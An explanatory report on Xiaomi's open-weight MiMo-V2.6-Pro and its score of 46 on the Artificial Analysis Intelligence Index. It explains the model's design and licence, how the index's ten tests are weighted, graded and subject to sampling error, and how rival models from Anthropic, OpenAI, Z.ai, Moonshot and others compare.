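# MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score of 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and its rivals in September 2026

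## What Xiaomi released and what the first place refers to

On 21 September 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a large language model that scored 46 out of 100 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This was the highest score of any open-weight model at the time. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so that others can download, run and alter it. Several proprietary models, which customers can use only through the maker's service or licensed partners, scored higher.

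Abroad, Xiaomi is better known for phones and electric cars than for AI, as Franzen notes in *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026). It began publicly expanding its MiMo family of models in 2025 and released three flagships in 2026: MiMo-V2-Pro in March, MiMo-V2.5-Pro in April and MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September. Reports of the September release differ by a day because of time zones. Franzen published his account on the evening of 21 September in California, while the Chinese news site IT之家, in *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026), puts the release in the early hours of 22 September, Beijing time.

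Artificial Analysis is a private company that tests AI models itself, independently of the results developers report, and publishes rankings of their ability, price and speed. Its Intelligence Index summarises ability as a weighted average of ten tests. *MiMo-V2.6-Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the company's page for the model, gives the score of 46 under version 4.3.2 of the index. That score is rounded from the 46.32 that Xiaomi gave, according to *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (Dotson, 2026). Artificial Analysis had given Xiaomi's March model 49 points and its April model 54, but on earlier versions of the index, so the lower score in September does not mean that the new model is weaker.

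### The model and its licence

MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters but uses only about 42 billion of them for any one token. A token is the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that language models read and write and that companies charge by. The model can use so few parameters at a time because it has a mixture-of-experts design. Many layers of such a model contain a large set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, each of these layers has 384 experts, and the router picks 8 of them for each token, as 雷峰网's *深度拆解 MiMo-V2.6* explains.

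In an ordinary model, computation per token and memory both grow with the number of parameters. With this design, each token takes about as much computation as in a model with 42 billion parameters, but the model needs the memory of one with a trillion, because the next token may use different experts and all of them must stay loaded. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill about a terabyte. Anyone may download MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but running it requires a server with many specialised chips, either owned or rented.

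The model accepts text, images, speech and video but produces only text. Xiaomi's launch demonstrations included playable 3D games and objects in the modelling program Blender. Because its output is text, the model has to make these by writing code or commands for other software to run.

Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, is one million tokens, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 1,500 A4 pages. If every layer used attention to relate each new token to everything before it, a window of that size would require a great deal of computation. Xiaomi's engineers therefore limited 60 of the model's 70 layers to looking back over only 128 tokens, while the other 10 look over the whole context, according to 雷峰网. The model also has a drafting component that proposes the next seven tokens in one pass. The main network then checks them in parallel, which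 speeds up the writing.

The long window is mainly useful to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a business application. 雷峰网 gives the example of a programming job: the model reads a large body of code, searches for the relevant files, changes a function, runs the tests and chooses its next action based on the terminal output. Material from the early steps has to stay available throughout, although most decisions depend on the last few results. Dotson describes an agent that operates a computer: it reads an instruction, looks at a screenshot or a video of the screen, and decides what to do next. A model that takes in images directly can do this without a second program to turn the screen into words. Several of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index are similar agent tasks.

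Xiaomi published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. It released the preceding series, MiMo-V2.5, under the same terms, which it said allowed free commercial use, further training and fine-tuning without additional authorisation. Franzen writes that a business can adapt the new model, run it on its own or rented hardware and build products on it without paying Xiaomi. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict commercial use, and Artificial Analysis labels these separately.

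Xiaomi and much of the press call the model "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact because it refers only to the parameters, not to the data or code used to produce them. Along with the weights, Xiaomi published a technical report. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) also mentions research resources for reinforcement learning, the form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the grades.

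The release included a smaller and cheaper model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, with 309 billion parameters (15 billion active per token), and a faster version of the flagship, MiMo-V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed. Franzen and Dotson report that Xiaomi claims UltraSpeed produces output at up to 20 times the normal speed, while the Chinese outlet 新智元 gives the figure as up to 10 times in *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). UltraSpeed was not among the downloads on launch day. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contained Pro, Flash and a third model with 9 billion parameters.

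In that collection, Hugging Face lists Pro at 524 billion parameters and Flash at 159 billion, each about half of Xiaomi's figure. The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face counts stored numbers, and Xiaomi's file format packs two parameters into many of them. Artificial Analysis lists Pro at 1.0 trillion.

### The meaning of "first of 114"

Artificial Analysis lists MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score of 46 with a rank of "#1 / 114". The rank covers only the 114 models in the model's comparison class, about a sixth of the 674 models in the charts on the same page.

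Artificial Analysis compares an open-weight model only with other open-weight models in the same size band: up to 4 billion parameters, 4 to 40 billion, 40 to 150 billion, or above 150 billion. MiMo-V2.6-Pro belongs in the top band, even by Hugging Face's lower count. The company ranks reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, against both reasoning and non-reasoning models, but it ranks non-reasoning models only against each other. The page for MiMo-V2.6-Pro covers the reasoning version, so its class consists of all open-weight models above 150 billion parameters, whether they reason or not.

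Every rank on the page is within this same class. For example, the model ranked 44th of 114 large open-weight models for output speed, a count that excludes small models and proprietary services.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46, one point more than GLM-5.3, the nearest open-weight rival that Xiaomi cited in its own comparison. It was 28 points above the class median of 18, but that gap is a poor measure of its lead because the class includes non-reasoning models and models of any age.

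Artificial Analysis compares proprietary models with models in the same price range, both open-weight and proprietary. A "#1" on a proprietary model's page therefore means something different from a "#1" on an open-weight model's page, and two models with different scores can each be first in their class. If Xiaomi had not released the weights, MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have been compared with a different set of models and might have ranked differently with the same 46 points.

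MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rank of first out of 114 does not show that it led all open-weight models, because the smaller ones are in other classes. Confirming that would require the full ranking, but reports from the time of the launch support it. Franzen calls it the top-performing open-weight model in the world on the index, and Dotson describes it as the highest-ranked open-weight model in the comparison at launch.

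### First among open-weight models, not first overall

MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked first among open-weight models on the index, but not first overall. Coverage of the release often confused the two. 新智元 lists three proprietary models above it on the same index: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 53 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 52.8 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 50.7. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was therefore fourth at best. It tied at 46 points with Grok 4.7, a proprietary model released the same day.

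According to TechNode, Xiaomi described its model as the highest-ranked open-weight model on the index and noted that the leading closed models scored 53. The confusion about first place comes more from headlines than from the company. The title of Mehta's *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that Xiaomi had overtaken Anthropic and OpenAI, but the article reports only the claim to be the most capable open-weight model on the index. 新智元's headline describes Xiaomi as slaying Grok 4.7, but the article gives the two models the same score and different prices.

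新智元 ranked the model first among Chinese models as well as among open ones, and Rakt (2026), in *Adieu DeepSeek et Kimi K3*, wrote that it had passed all other Chinese models on the ranking. The comparison with Chinese models includes proprietary ones and excludes open-weight models from other countries. The model could be first in that comparison and still be behind American proprietary ones.

Xiaomi's earlier flagships show how much a model's rank depends on which models it is compared with. When Artificial Analysis tested the March model, Xiaomi had not released its weights and offered it only through its own service. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) ranks it tenth on the overall leaderboard. A month later, the successor's weights were public, and Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) places that model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, first among open-weight models at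 54 points, tied with Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the proprietary models at 60, and two others scored 57. Xiaomi thus already shared the open-weight lead in April, behind similar proprietary competition, and held it alone in September.

Artificial Analysis adds models as they appear, so a model keeps first place only until a higher-scoring one is added. According to IT之家, Xiaomi was still advertising 46 points and first place worldwide among open models on 20 October, when it announced that MiMo-V2.6-Pro had become available in the software product WorkBuddy.

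## How the Intelligence Index turns ten tests into one score

Artificial Analysis runs a model on all ten tests and converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each number by the test's weight and adds the products to get a score out of 100, such as MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 46.

Agent work and general ability each count for 30% of the score, and coding and scientific reasoning each count for 20%. Artificial Analysis introduced these weights with version 4.3 of the index in September 2026 and kept them in version 4.3.2.

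| Test | Weight | Tasks | Grading | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | Elo rating from pass/fail checks and comparisons by judge models | Yes |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | 220 | Elo rating from comparisons by judge models | No |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Programs check the final state of the applications | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66, three runs each | Test programs, all of which must pass | No |
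| SciCode | 10% | 288 subproblems | Programs run the code | No |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% (accuracy 10%, non-hallucination 5%) | 6,000 questions | A grader model compares answers with the correct ones | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 100, five runs each | A grader model applies 1,275 criteria | No |
| AA-LCR | 5% | 100 questions | A grader model compares answers with the correct ones | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 2,158 questions | A grader model compares answers with the correct ones | No |
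| CritPt | 10% | 70, five runs each | The test authors' server checks answers | Answers only |

### What the model has to do

AA-Briefcase, which shares the highest weight with AA-Omniscience, simulates office projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four of them, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. For each task, the model receives an instruction and hundreds of files, such as emails, Slack messages, meeting transcripts and data exports. Some of the files contradict each other. The model must produce a finished document such as a financial model or a board presentation. It works on an isolated computer without internet access and has up to 500 turns, each consisting of one response and any tool use. When the test came out in June, the best model met every criterion on only 3% of the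 tasks.

GDPval-AA uses shorter, unconnected tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. The model may search the web. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band that labels every microphone and monitor and numbers the inputs and outputs.

In AutomationBench-AA, which the software company Zapier developed, the model carries out office routines across simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It has to find the right commands for each product itself. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model uses a command line to do a technical job in an area such as system administration, security or model training.

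The other six tests are closer to examinations. In SciCode, the model writes Python code for scientific calculations, with background notes by scientists in the prompt. CritPt consists of unpublished research-level physics problems whose answers are numbers, formulas or short programs. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. In AA-LCR, the model answers questions by reasoning across several documents totaling about 100,000 tokens. GDP.pdf also uses long professional documents, 4,592 pages in all, and the model gets one attempt at an answer, without tools.

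AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge on 42 topics and lets the model decline to answer. Accuracy, worth up to 10 points, is the share of questions it answers correctly. The non-hallucination score, worth up to 5, falls when the model gives wrong answers instead of admitting that it does not know. A model that declined every question would get all 5 points for non-hallucination and none for accuracy.

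Tests with private questions or answers make up 45% of the index. Artificial Analysis keeps this material private so that developers cannot train on it, but the amount withheld varies by test. The instructions, files and grading criteria for AA-Briefcase are all private. Only the solutions to CritPt are private (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company has published 600 of the 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions. The remaining 55% of the index uses public tasks, which are easier to game.

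### From test results to index points

Most results are percentages, and a model earns that percentage of the test's points. For example, a model that solves 40% of the Terminal-Bench tasks earns 4 of that test's 10 points.

AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA produce Elo ratings instead. An Elo rating summarises many comparisons between pairs of models, and beating a strong opponent raises it more than beating a weak one. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts the ratings with this formula:

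points = weight × (Elo − 500) / 2000

The index converts Elo ratings on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase to scores between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2000. Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 as 1. A rating of 1600 becomes 0.55, which adds 5.5 points to the index on GDPval-AA and 8.25 on AA-Briefcase because of its higher weight. Between 500 and 2500, an extra 100 Elo points adds 0.5 index points on GDPval-AA and 0.75 on AA-Briefcase.

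Comparisons only determine the differences between ratings, so the company has to fix one model's rating to set the scale. It sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on GDPval-AA and GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1000 on AA-Briefcase. In June, a rating of 1000 on GDPval-AA stood for human performance (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The September scale has no human reference point, so readers cannot tell from a rating of 1600 how a model compares with a person.

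Ratings also change as new models join the comparisons. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in a model's total when it adds the model. Sebastian Raschka, who copies the company's totals into a gallery of models, notes that the published AA-Briefcase rating can still change afterwards. A total calculated from the published scores may therefore differ slightly from the official one.

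The grading rules of two other tests affect the result considerably. AutomationBench-AA divides each task into objectives, which the model must achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. A model that achieves three of a task's four objectives without breaking a guardrail scores 75% on that task, but if it breaks even one guardrail it scores zero, even if it achieves all four objectives.

Partial credit for objectives raises scores considerably. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this test but achieved every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. Counting only fully completed tasks would have lowered its index score by about 1.3 points, even though the test makes up just 5% of the index.

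Under GDP.pdf's stricter rule, a model gets credit for an answer only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have almost 13 criteria on average. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass about 26% of tasks. Halving its mistakes, by raising that chance to 95%, would double its score to about 52%. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, so the share of perfect answers would be somewhat higher than this calculation implies. The best model in early September passed 33.2% of tasks.

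The following calculation for an invented model shows how a total in the mid-40s can come about.

| Test | Result | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Elo 1400 | 6.75 |
| GDPval-AA | Elo 1600 | 5.50 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 60% | 3.00 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 40% | 4.00 |
| SciCode | 55% | 5.50 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 40% | 4.00 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 60% | 3.00 |
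| GDP.pdf | 20% | 2.00 |
| AA-LCR | 70% | 3.50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 45% | 4.50 |
| CritPt | 30% | 3.00 |
| Total | | 44.75 |

The index combines fully solved tasks, partly solved tasks and positions on a rating scale whose end points Artificial Analysis chose, so a score of 46 does not mean that a model solved 46% of the tasks. If the company had set the upper end at 2000 instead of 2500, a rating of 1600 on GDPval-AA would have added 7.3 points instead of 5.5.

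A test's effect on the ranking depends on both its weight and how far apart the models' results are. GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is worth 1.9 index points. Its lead on AA-Briefcase in early September was about 85 Elo points, worth only 0.6 index points even though AA-Briefcase has a higher weight.

### Who does the grading

Programs grade AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench, SciCode and CritPt, which make up 35% of the index, without relying on a language model's judgement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades AA-Omniscience, GDP.pdf, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam, which make up another 40%. This grading leaves limited room for subjective judgement because the model either compares an answer with a known correct one or decides whether it meets a specific criterion. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-5.6 Luna after checking its grades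 against human judgement on AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam.

The remaining 25% comes from AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, where a judge model decides which of two pieces of work is better. For each comparison, Artificial Analysis draws one of three judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judge sees the task and both submissions, labelled A and B in random order, without the names of the models that produced them. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis first spreads the comparisons evenly across tasks, judges and opponents. It then concentrates on pairs with similar ratings, because a close match provides more information than a lopsided one.

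AA-Briefcase combines three kinds of result into one rating. The judges compare submissions for the quality of the analysis and, separately, for how professional they look. An older panel (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) applies pass/fail checks. Each check always goes to the same judge, so that every model faces the same standard. A program then turns the pass/fail results into wins and losses between pairs of models so that the company can combine them with the other two kinds of result.

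All three judges come from companies whose models are in the ranking, and language models often favour text like their own. This preference is hard to measure because when a Claude judge picks a Claude submission, the judge may be biased or the submission may really be better.

Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges to reduce this bias. Suppose a Claude judge chose Claude's work in 60% of comparisons that deserved an even split. It would raise Claude's GDPval-AA rating by about 70 Elo points (0.35 index points) if it were the only judge, but by about 23 Elo points (0.12 index points) as one of three. The panel helps less with tasks that contain audio or video, because GDPval-AA sends all of those to Gemini.

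The company has also tested directly for this bias on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index. It checked whether each of three judges favoured models from its own family and found "minimal bias". Two of those judges came from the same companies as the index's judges. The result is still only indirect evidence for the index, because all three were different models and they applied pass/fail criteria instead of choosing between two submissions.

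A judge's bias towards models from its own family would have little direct effect on MiMo-V2.6-Pro's place among open-weight models, because neither Xiaomi nor the makers of its closest open-weight rivals supply a judge. The bias could matter if one of these models had learned its style from a judge's family, or in a comparison with Claude or GPT models.

Changing the grader can shift a model's score by as much as the gap between neighbouring models. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the grader models for three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

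### How large the sampling error is

Each test has a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and each model attempts every task three times. If a model succeeds in 40% of its attempts and all 198 are independent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. But a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. If the three attempts at each task always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 66 observations, and the standard error would be 6 points. The actual standard error is between these two values. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, so it alone gives the index a standard error of 0.35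 to 0.6 points.

The table below extends the estimate to the other tests, using the invented model's results. The lower figure for SciCode applies if all 288 subproblems are independent, and the higher one applies if the parts of each of the 80 laboratory problems succeed or fail together. For the two Elo tests, each task counts as one win or loss against an equally strong opponent.

| Test | Standard error in index points |
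|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.35–0.60 |
| SciCode | 0.29–0.56 |
| CritPt | 0.24–0.55 |
| GDP.pdf | 0.18–0.40 |
| AA-Briefcase | 0.27 |
| AA-LCR | 0.23 |
| GDPval-AA | 0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.11 |
| AA-Omniscience | about 0.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA | about 0.1 |
| Whole index | 0.7–1.1 |

The total is much smaller than the sum of the rows because errors on different tests partly cancel out. The calculation adds the squares of the errors and takes the square root. Most of the uncertainty comes from the four tests at the top of the table. AA-Omniscience has a larger weight than any of those four, but it adds very little uncertainty because it has thousands of questions.

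Artificial Analysis' methodology page gives no margin of error for the index as a whole, but the company publishes 95% intervals for individual Elo ratings. On GDPval-AA in November, it listed intervals of ±18 to ±27 Elo points for the leading models, or roughly ±0.1 index points. That is about half of what the table above implies, probably because the company's intervals measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons. For Code2Video-AA, which it also grades by comparison, Artificial Analysis says the intervals do not cover variation across tasks or repeated runs.

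### How much a gap of one or two points can bear

Two models being compared face the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores but changes the gap between them little. The error of the gap should therefore be smaller than it would be if the models' errors were unrelated, in which case it would be about 1.4 times the error of a single score.

Suppose, for example, that model A solves 27 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and model B solves 24, each with one attempt. If each model were tested on a different set of 66 tasks, the standard error of this gap of 4.5 percentage points would be about 8.5 points. If they were tested on the same tasks and both solved 18 of them, A alone would solve another 9 and B alone another 6. The models' results would differ on only these 15 tasks, and the standard error of the gap would drop to 5.8 points.

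The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about one index point, whichever estimate of the index's error is used. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the gap's error only to the extent that some tasks are consistently harder than others. The lower estimate for the whole index, 0.7 points, assumes that repeated attempts at a task are unrelated, so the models' results have little in common and the gap's error is about 1 point. The higher estimate, 1.1 points, assumes that outcomes on a task are stable across attempts. If two models' results overlap about as much as in the example, the gap's error is also about 1.1 points.

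With an error of that size, a one-point lead is weak evidence. If nothing else is known about the two models, the chance that their order would reverse on a much larger set of similar tasks is roughly one in six for a one-point lead and about one in forty for a two-point lead. Scores would change less if the same tasks were repeated, because the selection of tasks would stay fixed.

Rounding also matters, because two models whose whole-number scores differ by one can be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points apart. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's unrounded score of 46.32 puts it between 0.8 and 1.8 points ahead of GLM-5.3, whose rounded score was 45. By the estimate above, there is about an 80% to 97% chance that MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the stronger of the two on this kind of work. The seven-point gap between it and Claude Fable 5.1 is far too large for sampling error to explain.

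These figures assume that the tests are sound. Artificial Analysis marked CritPt as "under review" on its page for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and a later revision of the test corrected errors and unclear wording in its problems. Repeating the tests more times does not reduce such faults, which may affect some models more than others.

### What the index leaves out

Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily text-based and in English. The company tests 16 languages, including Chinese, for a separate multilingual index. It also measures visual reasoning and speech separately, so most of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's ability to take in images, speech and video does not count towards the 46.

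Image input can still help a model indirectly. In GDP.pdf, models that accept images receive pictures of the pages as well as the text, while other models get only the text. In AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, models that accept images can also view their documents before submitting them. According to Artificial Analysis, the two models with the best-looking work when AA-Briefcase came out did this an average of 21 and 12 times per task, while GPT-5.4 Mini averaged only two.

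The index barely measures how well a model works with a person. In AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, the model cannot ask the user questions, so it has to make its own assumptions where the instructions are unclear. In version 4.3, AutomationBench-AA replaced 𝜏³-Banking, a test with a simulated bank customer.

None of the ten tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The guardrails in AutomationBench-AA come closest to a safety test, but they cover mistakes in office routines, and that test is worth 5 points. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

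## How the rivals scored on the same tests

At least six proprietary models scored higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro when Xiaomi released it, and a seventh tied with it. The table ranks these models and the ones MiMo-V2.6-Pro outscored, using September 2026 results from version 4.3 or 4.3.2 of the index. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had the same rounded scores just after Xiaomi's release as when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, so results from the two versions can be ranked together.

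| Model | Maker | Weights | Parameters, where known (active per token) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Proprietary | – | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Proprietary | – | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Proprietary | – | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Proprietary | – | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | Proprietary | – | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Proprietary | – | 47 |
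| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Open | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 46 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | Proprietary | – | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 753 billion (40 billion) | 45 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | Proprietary | – | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open | 2.8 trillion | 42 to 46 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | Open | 320 billion | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | Proprietary | – | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Proprietary | – | 41 |
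| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | Open | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | – | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | Proprietary | – | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | Open | – | 36 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | Open | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 26 |

Many reasoning models have several effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. Every setting that Artificial Analysis names for a score in the table is the model's highest.

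Kimi K3's score is given as a range because the announcement of version 4.3 names it and GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight models without giving their scores. The announcement ranks GLM-5.3-Flash third, with 42 points, so Kimi K3 scored at least about 42. It cannot have scored more than 46, because 新智元 reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro passed it.

The DeepSeek model that scored 36 appears under two names. Franzen calls it DeepSeek V4.1 Pro, while Artificial Analysis calls it DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with a suffix that looks like an August date. Artificial Analysis ran the test, so its label is more likely to be right. Its label also better explains why DeepSeek's light model scored three points higher than the heavy one, since the light model would then be newer, whereas Franzen's label puts both in the same generation.

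MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi's flagship from April (bottom row), scored 26 on version 4.3, so its successor gained 20 points in five months. According to Franzen, the April model already had 1.02 trillion parameters with 42 billion active, so the gain did not come from a larger network. 新智元 describes the gain as a doubling of intelligence. The ratio of the two scores is about 1.8, but it means little because part of the index consists of Elo ratings whose zero point Artificial Analysis chose.

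Size also explains little of the order among the other open-weight models. Kimi K3 scored lower than MiMo-V2.6-Pro despite having almost three times as many parameters, and Qwen3.8 scored lower than GLM-5.3-Flash despite having more than seven times as many.

### The open-weight models it overtook

GLM-5.3 was the closest open-weight rival with a known score. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai (智谱), announced the model on 14 August 2026 and opened API access to customers on 19 August, according to 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*. Z.ai kept the base of the previous model, GLM-5.2, and expanded the later stages of training to improve coding, long agent tasks and cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses almost as many parameters per token as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but it accepts only text.

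Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to test the model's safety first, because it had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Artificial Analysis' model page from this period, *GLM-5.3 (max)*, therefore lists GLM-5.3 as proprietary. The model ranked eighth of 181 in its price class on version 4.1.1 of the index. A German version of the page, *GLM-5.3 (Max)*, gives the later score of 45 and compares the model with other open-weight models of similar size.

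Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other model in the table whose size is known. At release, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third on the index of the time, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that Moonshot planned to release the weights. Kimi K3's main advance was in agent work. Its rating on GDPval-AA, the test of short professional tasks, was 1668, up from 1190 for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6.

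Moonshot also changed how information passes between the network's layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that a model with this change matched one with standard connections while using 20% less computation in training. By August, GLM-5.3 had almost matched Kimi K3 on the index, so two open-weight models already shared the lead before Xiaomi's release.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller, cheaper version of GLM-5.3, followed in late August, when 24/7 Wall St.'s *GLM-5.3-Flash scores 57* (2026) reproduced Artificial Analysis' first results for it. The 57 is from an earlier version of the index.

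Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Artificial Analysis lists the open-weight model that scored 40 as "Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B", after its total and active parameters. In agent tests in August, Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3% on 𝜏³-Banking, slightly more than Grok 4.6, and its GDPval-AA rating was statistically level with that of Claude Fable 5. Version 4.3 of the index no longer includes 𝜏³-Banking.

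### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (Franzen calls it xAI) released two proprietary models, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Grok 4.6 accepts text and images and has a context window of 500,000 tokens, half that of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. SpaceXAI has not disclosed the size of Grok 4.6.

Grok 4.6's strongest results were on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5 had a higher rating on GDPval-AA. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects, Grok 4.6 needed about 53 turns per task, versus about 103 for Claude Opus 5. When that article was published, Grok 4.6 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and just ahead of Kimi K3.

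Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model. According to *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), SpaceXAI also gave it a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. The company aimed the model at coding and office work and trained it to check its own results more carefully.

### The lighter models from Google and DeepSeek

Two of the models that Franzen uses to show how high MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranks are light models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it beats by five points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it beats by seven. Google and DeepSeek use the name "Flash" for models that are smaller, faster and cheaper than their flagships, so these leads don't show that Xiaomi's flagship beats either company's best model. Xiaomi's own counterpart to these models is MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

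DeepSeek's light models were strong for their class. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that an earlier one, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, might be the best value of any model then available, and noted that Artificial Analysis ranked it above the 428-billion-parameter MiniMax M3. On GDPval-AA, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating is fixed at 1600 and Grok 4.6 is rated 1661, which means Grok should win about 59% of direct comparisons between them. That lead is worth only 0.3 index points, and the two models are about five points apart overall, so most of the gap comes from other tests.

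### Which tests produced the scores

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives that model's result on every test in version 4.3. SpaceXAI published three of the results for Grok 4.7, and *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports Artificial Analysis' figures for AA-Omniscience. The table converts each result to index points using version 4.3's weights.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Index points | Grok 4.7 | Index points |
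|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Elo 1538 | 7.79 | Elo 1657 | 8.68 |
| GDPval-AA | Elo 1661 | 5.81 | Elo 1695 | 5.98 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 67.0% | 3.35 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 17.2% | 1.72 | 38.0% | 3.80 |
| SciCode | 53.0% | 5.30 | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 46.2% | 4.62 | 47% | 4.70 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 60.3% | 3.01 | 71% | 3.55 |
| GDP.pdf | 17.2% | 1.72 | – | – |
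| AA-LCR | 81.0% | 4.05 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.1% | 4.41 | – | – |
| CritPt | 19.7% | 1.97 | – | – |
| Total | | 43.75 | | 46 |

The calculated total for Grok 4.6 matches its published score of 44. Grok's AA-Omniscience results come from a later revision of the questions, so the official total may differ slightly from the calculated one, and the two models' results on that test are not strictly comparable.

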